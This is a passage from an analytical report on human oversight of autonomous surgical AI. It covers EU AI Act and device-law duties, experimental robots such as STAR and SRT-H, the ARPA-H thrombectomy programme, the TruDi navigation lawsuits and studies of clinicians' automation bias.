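Point (e) is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the needle is halfway through the skin, the robot could freeze, pull the needle back or finish the stitch, and the safest choice may depend on why the surgeon pressed the button. The surgeon must then be able to finish by hand. Knee surgeons in Singapore found that abandoning a robot partway through an operation could itself harm the patient, so the maker would need to test both the stop and what follows it.

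The weakest point is (b). The maker has to help the overseer remain aware of automation bias, which is much easier than showing that the overseer resists it. A company might try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, but surgeons who have read it could still accept a wrong plan after watching the robot produce two hundred good ones.

How strict Article 14 is in practice therefore depends on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An assessor using a checklist would confirm that the wound robot comes with a stop button and a training course, while an experiment would test whether surgeons caught planted errors.

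An experiment needs many planted errors to be convincing. Suppose the maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that surgeons miss fewer than 5% of planted errors. If they missed 5%, the chance that they would catch *n* in a row would be 0.95 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. Surgeons would therefore have to catch 59 planted errors in a row, and the maker would need more trials if they missed any. A company developing a surgical robot could afford this, but the errors would have to be rare enough in each session that the surgeons did not come to expect them.

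### What the hospital must do

Article 14 binds the system's maker, which the Act calls the "provider". The hospital is the "deployer", and its main duties are in Article 26. It must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system performs and, if the system appears dangerous, suspend its use and report the problem. Where the hospital controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months.

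For the wound robot, competence would mean being able to close the wound by hand as well as to operate the machine. If a senior surgeon leaves a trainee to watch the last stitches, the trainee must have the authority to stop the robot without first finding the senior surgeon. Support presumably includes time. A hospital that asked one surgeon to watch robots in four operating rooms would struggle to show that it had provided enough, although Article 26 sets no maximum number of robots per surgeon.

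The omnibus weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the person overseeing a high-risk system to be competent. A hospital could meet the literacy duty with a general course on AI, but that course would not be enough for the surgeon watching the wound robot.

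### No approval before each act

Article 14 does not require a surgeon to approve a plan or each stitch. A person who watches the robot and can stop it may be enough, which would make the legal minimum human-on-the-loop. The article explicitly requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify the match. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

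Lawmakers therefore knew how to require confirmation before action but did not require it for surgery. The delay from pausing at every stitch is a weak reason not to require confirmation before the few irreversible acts.

A notified body could still decide that a particular robot needs such a pause, because paragraph 3 ties oversight to risk and autonomy. It might accept continuous sewing of skin but require confirmation before a robot clips a duct. What a surgeon has to approve will therefore depend largely on the manufacturer's risk analysis and how closely the notified body examines it, so two notified bodies could reach different answers about similar robots.

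### What the technical standards add

Detailed technical standards could reduce those differences. Manufacturers usually show that they comply with EU product law by following *harmonised standards*, which give a presumption of conformity.

Two documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, are the most relevant to surgical robots. IEC 80601-2-77 sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. IEC TR 60601-4-1 covers medical equipment with a degree of autonomy and is the source of the four functions that Lee and colleagues used to grade robots. It helps manufacturers determine how autonomous a device is and account for that when assessing its risks. Because it is a technical report, it gives guidance without binding limits and does not set a level of autonomy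 at which a surgeon must approve the plan.

According to the Johner Institute, the safety requirements of the Medical Device Regulation do not explicitly address closed-loop systems. The general duties still apply, including the duty to make devices with a measuring function accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose. The maker of the wound robot would therefore have to show that the blood-flow sensor works and state its limits of accuracy. However, the regulation has no specific requirement on how much the robot may change its plan in response to a reading.

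### The move to 2028

The omnibus was published as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and took effect three days later. A table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, shows that the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for uses of AI that are high-risk in their own right, such as screening job applicants.

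| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus takes effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI rules with product rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace duties under the AI Act |
| Late January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
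| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Robots already on sale may be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model in the EU before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company with a nearly finished robot therefore has a reason to launch it before that date. The exemption also covers hospitals that use the model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in 2030, but it is unclear whether this includes robots sold to public hospitals.

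The omnibus kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so they remain subject to the AI Act's direct requirements. It moved the machinery law from Section A to Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery law instead.

Where a product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can still limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It would struggle to justify limiting Article 14, which covers human oversight, because the Medical Device Regulation contains so little on supervising a machine that acts by itself. The Commission cannot limit the hospital's duty in Article 26.

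### The dispute over the device law

A second reform, the revision of the Medical Device Regulation that the Commission proposed in December 2025, could change more. The European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee left the proposal largely unchanged. The full Parliament was due to vote later in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Any reform also needs the agreement of the member states' governments.

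Industry has mostly welcomed the direction. *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), a statement by the German trade association Pharma Deutschland, praised many improvements in the committee's draft report. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a conference in Barcelona wanted a more streamlined AI framework for health products but also warned against relying too much on AI.

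One argument for simpler rules is that they would reduce duplication. A device maker already has to manage risks, run a quality system and submit to a notified body, so a second set of requirements on the same subjects could add paperwork without making the robot safer. The European Parliament and Council accepted a version of this argument in the omnibus, and also conceded that the standards companies needed were late and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. The burden matters to patients too, and the EU has already extended the deadlines for older devices because it feared shortages and the loss of critical products.

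On the day of the committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The group is not neutral, because its members earn money from such checks, and it does not speak for patients. But its concern is well founded for autonomous robots, which patients can't check for themselves. Duplication is a good reason to merge two risk files into one, but not to drop a requirement that the device law doesn't contain.

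The Commission has to add the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery law, but it doesn't have to add the duties that Article 26 places on the user. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the maker of the wound robot would still have to provide a stop button. The AI Act would no longer require the hospital to put someone competent beside the robot, though the new device law might.

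## Experimental robots that operate without a surgeon's hands

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has sewn intestine in live pigs. A later robot, SRT-H, has clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders outside the body. Both are research systems that Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, helped to build. They differ most in what a person had to approve. In the live pigs, an operator approved STAR's plan and the firing of its needle, whereas SRT-H chose its own next step every few seconds.

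### How STAR sews intestine

After removing a diseased length of bowel, a surgeon must join the two open ends so that nothing leaks. This step, called anastomosis, requires stitches of even depth and spacing, which should suit a robot. But the bowel keeps moving, so the robot can't rely on a plan made in advance.

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how STAR plans its stitches during the operation. One robotic arm holds a motorised suturing tool. Another holds cameras that map the surface of the bowel in three dimensions and track fluorescent markers glued to its corners. When the operator asks for a plan, a neural network detects the pause between breaths, and the software maps the bowel while it is still. The software then proposes two plans, one with stitches spaced evenly 3 millimetres apart and one with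 extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It also predicts where the tool might hit tissue and discards unusable plans. The operator chooses and approves one of the two.

STAR moves to the first stitch, passes the needle through the tissue, waits for a human assistant to clear the loose thread and pulls the stitch tight. It fires the needle, which takes half a second, between breaths, when the bowel stays still for about 1.1 seconds. After each stitch, the cameras check the markers again. If one has moved more than 3 millimetres, STAR prompts the operator to request and approve a new plan. If a stitch misses one of the two layers of tissue, the operator adjusts the tool's position and has the robot repeat it.

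### What the operator approved in live pigs

STAR followed this procedure on artificial bowel. For its operations on four live pigs, the team also had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle. The robot offered fewer plans and replanned less often. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review, says STAR "needs only human approval of the plan", which leaves out the operator's role in stitching the live pigs.

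The operator also had to correct many stitches. STAR placed 86 stitches in the four pigs, 57 of them (66%) correctly on the first attempt. For the other 29, the operator moved the tool by an average of 3.9 millimetres and a maximum of 8. On artificial bowel, STAR had placed 83% correctly on the first attempt. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the lower rate in pigs to differences in the animals' size, gas leaking from the abdomen, and swollen tissue that sometimes didn't fit into the tool's jaws.

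Approving the needle's firing probably protected the pigs more than approving the plan did. The two plans differed only in stitch spacing, and many of the errors arose after the plan was approved, when the tool or the tissue was slightly out of place. Just before the needle fired, the operator could look at the tissue already held in the jaws. Waiting for the operator's approval did little harm, because the robot could fire during the next pause in breathing.

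The operator supervised STAR on two-dimensional video, which gave less information than the three-dimensional map the robot planned from. The team considered the video sufficient, but depth is hard to judge on it, and a needle that catches only one layer of bowel leaves a gap. The team planned to add a sensor that would check for both layers before the needle fired, which would also relieve the operator of one task.

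### STAR against surgeons

Most of the comparison with surgeons used artificial bowel, which a machine moved to imitate breathing. Four surgeons sewed by hand through small incisions and also with a da Vinci robot.

| On artificial bowel | STAR | Surgeons by hand | Surgeons with a da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
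| Average gap between stitches | 3.1 mm | 2.3 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Variation in the gap, relative to its average | 26% | 45% | 41% |

STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced than the surgeons' but also further apart. The planned distance for STAR was three millimetres, whereas the surgeons had been told to sew as they would in a patient and chose smaller gaps. The extra attempts also aren't equivalent, because a surgeon who withdrew a needle was correcting their own mistake, whereas the operator corrected STAR's misses. The table therefore compares surgeons with a robot and its human supervisor, and doesn't show how STAR would have done alone.

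The only comparison for the live operations was one pig that a surgeon sewed by hand. The surgeon placed 12 of 21 stitches (57%) correctly the first time, so STAR's higher rate of 66% could easily be due to chance. The surgeon took 26 minutes, while STAR took 62 on average, including about 19 for planning and supervision.

After a week, the team saw no difference in healing between the pigs STAR had operated on and the surgeon's one pig. The researchers also inflated the joined bowel to find the pressure at which it leaked, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held to that limit, but STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks. Two early leaks in four joins are weak support for that conclusion, but one control animal is too few to show that the surgeon did better.

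These operations show that a robot can sew moving bowel inside a breathing animal when a person helps it often. The robot's part took about an hour of a four-hour procedure. A surgeon had already cut the bowel, lined up its ends and hung them in place with threads, so STAR didn't have to find the bowel or decide what to remove.

### A robot that gives itself instructions

STAR's engineers wrote out its sequence of steps, whereas SRT-H learned by imitating people who operated a research version of the da Vinci (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *SRT-H*, 2025). In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger divided gallbladder removal into three large parts, and the robot did one of them. It put three clips on the bile duct that leads from the gallbladder and three on the artery beside it, then cut the duct and the artery between the clips. The researchers split this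 part into 17 tasks, beginning with grasping the gallbladder.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the system's two layers, each with its own AI model. Every three seconds, the upper model processes the five latest frames from the camera inside the operating area. It outputs the next task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and whether the robot needs to correct a mistake. If so, it also outputs a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, which replaces the task instruction. The lower model uses the resulting instruction and the camera images to produce about two seconds of movement.

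Correction matters because small chances of failure add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 tasks independently succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about 84% of the time (0.99^17). On the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the team says it would rather build a system that recovers from small mistakes than try to eliminate every one.

The training data therefore included mistakes. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all. In some of them, the operator began with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover. Two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the dataset, although Krieger spoke on the radio of learning from expert surgeons.

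All the demonstrations came from 34 pig gallbladders, roughly 530 per organ. To reuse each organ, the assistants worked with non-locking clips and usually stopped before closing the scissors. The model was therefore trained on many movements but only 34 examples of anatomy.

### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The researchers then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen. It completed all 17 tasks on each without anyone correcting it. People still reloaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors while the robot paused automatically. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one case, the clip applier closed in on both tubes at once, and the upper model redirected it to one of them.

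The upper model selected the right next task 97% of the time but the right type of correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed after a poor correction because the model reassessed the scene three seconds later. In a small comparison, SRT-H moved more smoothly than one expert surgeon but was about 41% slower. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that someone could intervene.

Eight successes in a row are encouraging for a first test, but they are too few to show that the failure rate is low. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, researchers would need 299 consecutive successes.

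The organs were also easier to operate on than many patients. People had already dissected each training organ until the two tubes were clearly visible and separate. They excluded about 10% of the organs because the tubes crossed, the artery branched or the anatomy was otherwise abnormal. If they chose the eight test organs in the same way, the perfect score doesn't show how well the robot would handle unusual anatomy.

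The robot's instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which Hansen and colleagues say are typically the duct and the artery. People had already decided which tubes were safe to cut when they selected and dissected the organ, so SRT-H didn't have to. The experiment left the most dangerous judgement to humans, because surgeons who injure the common bile duct have often misread the anatomy.

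The team moved the robot's starting position and, as Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports, added dyes that looked like blood. SRT-H coped with both changes. But the dye only changed the colour of the image, while blood from a cut artery keeps flowing, hides the vessel and has to be stopped. The organs also didn't move with breathing, and in the training setup a third robotic arm held each gallbladder still.

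### Correcting a robot by talking to it

Because the lower model takes instructions in words, a surgeon could in principle replace the upper model's instruction with a spoken one. The *SRT-H* page presents this as a design aim and adds that the system should ideally learn from each human correction. Nobody intervened in the eight test operations, so they didn't test how well spoken correction works.

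A surgeon could use speech to correct small errors of position, such as a gripper a few millimetres too far to the left, but speech would be too slow for sudden bleeding, when the surgeon needs a control that stops the robot at once. Krieger also told Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand.

The written instructions could also help with approval. A surgeon who reads that the robot is about to cut the left tube can object, as long as the robot waits. SRT-H already pauses before most clips and cuts so that people can reload clips or change tools. A surgeon could check the anatomy during those pauses without making the operation much longer.

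Approving the instruction would still be a weaker safeguard than approving the movement, because the lower model may carry out a correct instruction badly. When the clip applier reached for both tubes, the mistake was presumably in the movement, since no task called for clipping both together. Surgeons can't approve a complete plan for SRT-H beforehand, as they do when a robot mills a knee. The order of its tasks is known in advance, but it works out the movements as it goes.

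### Live rabbits in 2026

In July 2025, Krieger said that his team would next test its robot on live pigs, then run a first study in people if the robot proved safe and effective. A Korean team has since tested another robot that learned by imitation, this one in live rabbits. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded the surgeon removing rabbits' appendixes. They trained a model on 849 recordings from four live rabbits and used it to control two robotic arms in four others.

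The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also pressed a key to start each phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument and cutting. Within each phase, the model controlled the movement of the instruments and the timing of the electric current that burned through the tissue. The current could flow only if an operator had enabled it and the cutting jaws were closed.

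The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits and was in control for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, one arm started in a position from which it couldn't move properly. A safety system stopped it before it touched any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The keypresses gave the surgeon a real decision just before an irreversible act. The team had intended to have software recognise the phases, but during the live operations the software agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time. In simulation, similar software had cut the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%, because a robot makes the wrong movements when its software misidentifies the phase. The team doesn't claim that the robot is fully autonomous.

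It reports that in one series of designs, the models that copied the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately were less safe in simulated operations. As the average copying error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each design had only 16 runs, but a regulator who judged a model by how closely it imitated surgeons could have picked the least safe one.

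| | STAR | SRT-H | The rabbit robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Four live pigs | Eight pig organs outside the body | Four live rabbits |
| The robot's part | Stitches to join the bowel | Clips and cuts on the duct and artery | Grasping, lifting and cutting off the appendix |
| Human decisions on the way | The plan, the needle and 29 corrections | None about the tissue | The start of each phase |
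| Result | 86 stitches, 57 right first time | Eight of eight | Three of four |
| Still untested | Finding and cutting the bowel | Bleeding, breathing and abnormal anatomy | Human patients and longer operations |

Some reports of robots operating alone describe remote-controlled surgery. In July 2026, Curl (2026) explained below the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* that surgeons had controlled the robots remotely. The researchers' own account, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), covers two gallbladder removals in live pigs. The points where the instruments entered the body kept shifting because the pigs were breathing and the robots' bases drifted slightly. An autonomous robot would have to compensate for the same movements.

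Breathing is a bigger problem in the chest, where an error can damage one of the great vessels near the heart. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review of chest surgery, predicts that this will delay autonomous robots there. Surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals in September 2026, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

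### The AIR programme

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to a more ambitious attempt, the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) programme. The agency says that if the programme succeeds, robots will perform entire interventions "without direct human input".

Its main target is thrombectomy, the removal of a clot that blocks a large blood vessel in the brain. A specialist threads a thin tube through the arteries and pulls the clot out. Four teams are building robots to do this, and a fifth is building a simulator to test them. Two more teams are developing "microbots", tiny devices that would work inside the body.

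| Team | What it is developing |
|---|---|
| Siemens Healthineers | A robot that uses X-ray images and learned navigation to travel through blood vessels |
| Philips North America | A fluid-driven steerable tube, with software that learns by imitation |
| Magnendo | A robot that moves a magnet to steer a wire through the vessels |
| University of California, San Diego | A soft robot that "grows" through the vessels to the brain |
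| Kitware | A virtual test bed for the four robots above |
| Stanford University | A magnetic device without a tether that breaks up and removes clots |
| University of California, Berkeley | A crawling robot the size of a small pen cap, for the sinuses and the fluid-filled spaces of the brain |

Philips can receive up to $33.7 million, Magnendo up to $32 million and Siemens up to $31.1 million, according to MedTech Dive. Payment depends on progress, and the teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a bench or in a biological model after 24 months, then fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months.

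A team could therefore meet the final milestone without treating a living person or animal. A cadaver has human arteries, but nobody can see whether a patient would have recovered or bled into the brain. Kitware will publish its data and software, which should make it easier for other companies to seek authorisation. But if its simulated arteries are unrealistic, all four robots could pass with the same weakness.

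### The argument from access

ARPA-H argues for autonomy because most stroke patients who need a thrombectomy don't get one. Its *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* page estimates that 335,000 Americans are eligible each year and 12% receive the treatment, which leaves about 295,000 without it. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that offers thrombectomy, and there are too few trained surgeons. The agency says every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs, so an hour's delay would add 234 days if the damage builds up steadily.

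Distance can't explain the whole shortfall. If half the eligible patients lived within an hour of a suitable hospital, and every treated patient came from that half, only 24% of those living nearby would be getting the treatment. The rest of the nearby patients would be missing out for other reasons, such as a shortage of specialists, a late call for help or a missed diagnosis. A robot at the local hospital could help with the shortage of specialists, but it can't treat a patient who arrives too late or whose stroke nobody recognises.

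### A surgeon at a distance

When a patient is far from a surgeon, the surgeon could control the robot from another hospital. In a demonstration reported in Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H launches program to fund autonomous stroke-treating robots*, an operator in Jacksonville, Florida, used a system from the robotics company Sentante to remove a clot from a human cadaver in Dundee, Scotland. Kelly (2026) reports in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* that device companies are preparing for a time when more patients could have surgeons who are often hundreds of miles away.

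Remote operation has a clear advantage over autonomy because nobody has to prove that software can make the necessary judgements. A trained person sees the images, guides the tube and can change course when an artery looks different from what they expected. The experiment on a cadaver in Dundee tested the connection and the controls, but it couldn't show whether living patients would recover.

A remote surgeon depends on a connection to the robot, while an autonomous robot could continue without one but would then have no specialist to consult. In both cases, the local hospital still needs the robot, scanning equipment and staff who can prepare the patient and respond to bleeding, which weakens ARPA-H's promise of treatment at the nearest hospital.

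The shortage of specialists is a stronger argument for autonomy than for remote operation. To treat all 335,000 patients, surgeons would have to perform about eight times as many thrombectomies as they do now. Remote operation would save travel and let a specialist with a quiet night help a busy region, but each operation would still occupy one specialist from start to finish. It could probably improve access sooner than autonomy could, but an eightfold increase would still require many more surgeons.

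The two approaches can also work together. MedTech Dive describes the Siemens project as an "autonomous remote" robot. A robot could steer through the easier arteries by itself while a distant specialist supervised and took over near the clot. That specialist might cover several hospitals, as long as no two patients needed them at once.

ARPA-H's own figures suggest that human approval need not add much to a patient's disability. If every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability, a specialist who took two minutes to check the scan and approve the procedure would add about eight days, while an hour's journey to another hospital would add 234. The need to treat strokes quickly therefore justifies avoiding the journey but is a poor reason to skip a two-minute approval. Repeated pauses would add more disability, so designers would have to reserve them for the decisions that matter most.

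### What a person could still approve

"Without direct human input" could mean that nobody steers the robot, or that nobody decides whether it should operate. Only the second meaning would make the treatment AI-authorised. ARPA-H describes robots that perform the intervention, but a doctor could still diagnose the stroke and decide that the robot should start.

The decision to start a thrombectomy would carry more weight if an autonomous robot performed it. A surgeon can begin, find the artery too twisted and stop. A doctor who starts an autonomous robot would have to decide beforehand when it must stop, which vessels it may enter, how many times it may try to pull out the clot and what it must do if an artery tears. The robot would need new approval to go beyond those limits. This would be closer to ordering a powerful drug with a maximum dose than to approving a surgical plan, because nobody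 would have agreed to the robot's exact movements.

A robot that reaches a limit can't just wait, since the clot is still blocking blood from the brain. Someone has to decide whether to continue, withdraw the tube or send the patient elsewhere. The doctor who approves the start should know who will make that decision and how quickly they can be reached. With an untethered microbot, a stop command might leave the device in the artery, so the team would also need a tested way to get it out.

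Consent is also difficult because most people don't expect a stroke, and when it comes they may be unable to speak or follow an explanation. People with an implanted defibrillator, by contrast, agree to its automatic shocks long before they need one. For a stroke patient, a relative may have to decide within minutes, or doctors may have to rely on the rules for emergency treatment. Whoever decides should know whether a surgeon will control the robot, watch it or be unavailable. They should also know the alternative, which may be a surgeon working remotely a few minutes later or no thrombectomy at all.

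## When the surgeon relies on the machine: the TruDi navigation system and tests of human checking

A surgeon who makes every cut by hand may still depend on a machine to know where the instrument is. In sinus surgery, the surgeon works through the nostrils, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the head with blood. A navigation system shows the tip of the instrument on a scan of the patient's head. TruDi, a navigation system sold by the US company Acclarent, gained AI functions in 2021. Two patients who had strokes after operations that used it have since sued.

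TruDi moves nothing by itself, so the surgeon makes every movement. That protects the patient only if the surgeon's information is right or the surgeon can tell when it is wrong.

### How TruDi finds an instrument

According to a copy of the company's 2023 summary for the FDA on Innolitics's site, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the forehead compensates for head movements. As with the knee-milling robot, somebody also has to register the patient, here by using a probe to match the face to the scan.

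Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* describes two AI functions. TruSeg labels structures on the scan, such as the eyes and brain, so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest route between two points that doesn't cross bone.

A surgeon could therefore receive wrong information in several ways, and each needs a different check. The checks in the table are suggestions based on how the system works.

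| What goes wrong | What the surgeon sees | A check that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor registration | Instruments appear in the wrong place | Touch a bony landmark and compare it with the screen |
| The software misjudges the shape of one tool | Only that tool appears in the wrong place | Repeat the landmark check with each new tool |
| TruSeg mislabels or misses a structure | The instrument is in the right place, but an alert comes late or never | Compare the labels with the scan before the operation |
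| TruPath proposes a poor route | A plausible line that runs close to something delicate | Plan a route independently, then compare |

### The reports and the lawsuits

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report from February 2026, counted the reports about TruDi that the FDA received before and after AI was added to the system. In about three years before the change, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the four years after, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of those reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. In one case, cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured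 the base of the patient's skull.

Erin Ralph had her operation in Fort Worth, Texas, on 23 June 2022 (the date is from court filings cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436*, 2026). The surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Ralph's lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The same surgeon performed the same kind of operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and she had a stroke that day.

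Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, ignored the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting documents from the public. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014. By 2024 he had received more than $550,000, at least $135,000 of it for work related to TruDi, so he presumably knew the system better than most of its users.

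Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed TruDi. The FDA summary does name Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the applicant. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent from Johnson & Johnson in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. Both lawsuits were still in progress when Reuters published its report.

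### Why the reports cannot prove the cause

The FDA warns against comparing report counts, such as TruDi's eight and 100. Its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that the reports cannot establish how often an event happens, whether it has become more common or what caused it. People leave many events unreported, make mistakes in reports and sometimes report one event several times. The reports also don't show how often surgeons use a device. Reports about TruDi rose ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons used it in nine times as many operations after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed.

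Navigation systems also had problems before anyone added AI to TruDi. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found 1,565 reports about such systems from 2018 to 2022, including 427 events of imprecision and 14 leaks of cerebrospinal fluid. Leaks were far more common when the navigation was imprecise. Balloon surgery also has its own risks, and ENTtoday's *What are the adverse events related to balloon sinuplasty (BSP)?* (2020) lists these leaks among the most common events in reports from 2008 to the start of 2019, well before TruDi had AI.

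The most common complaint about TruDi is that it showed instruments in the wrong place. This suggests a problem with tracking or registration more than with the AI, which labels the anatomy, though a faulty software update could have affected both. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using one type of curette, a scraping tool, with TruDi until they had new software, because the screen showed the tool's tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change and doesn't mention AI. The recall shows that a software change can mislead surgeons about where an instrument is, but it doesn't explain the two strokes, which followed balloon procedures.

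There is also evidence in TruDi's favour. UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) tested version 2.3, from the same generation of software as the recalled version, in routine operations. It found that 80% of the positions were within a millimetre of the true location, which was better than surgeons expected. Senior surgeons got more accurate results than trainees, mainly because they were better at registration, yet the least experienced person in the room often does that step. The study measured typical accuracy, and a system that is usually accurate can still fail badly in a few operations. Those failures may even be more dangerous because surgeons have learned to trust the system.

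The Houston researchers used screen snapshots and TruDi's case log. If a hospital has kept the log, an investigator might be able to do the same after an injury and find out whether the position was wrong, the label was wrong, or both were right and the surgeon made the mistake. The investigator would learn far more this way than from many more reports.

The FDA may have trouble doing such work itself. Current and former agency scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in its main unit for testing these devices lost their jobs or left in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the FDA was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product.

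### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

If the allegations about TruDi are true, surgeons acted on information they didn't realise was wrong. Researchers have tested how often that happens by giving clinicians bad advice, though mostly outside surgery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface design and who is accountable, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

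In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians descriptions of real hospital patients struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. They judged three cases alone and six with an AI, which was wrong about at least one condition in three of the six. For the conditions on which the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when given the wrong advice.

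Some of the clinicians used a version that hid its doubtful predictions and instead displayed a message deferring to the clinician. Their accuracy was 55%, but they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They had confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was healthy, yet many seem to have taken it that way. A surgeon could similarly take the absence of a TruSeg alert to mean that nothing important is nearby.

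*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers graded 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A hospital would probably soon stop using an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, but the opening run of good advice is realistic, because a surgeon who has used a navigation system without trouble for a year has had a much longer one.

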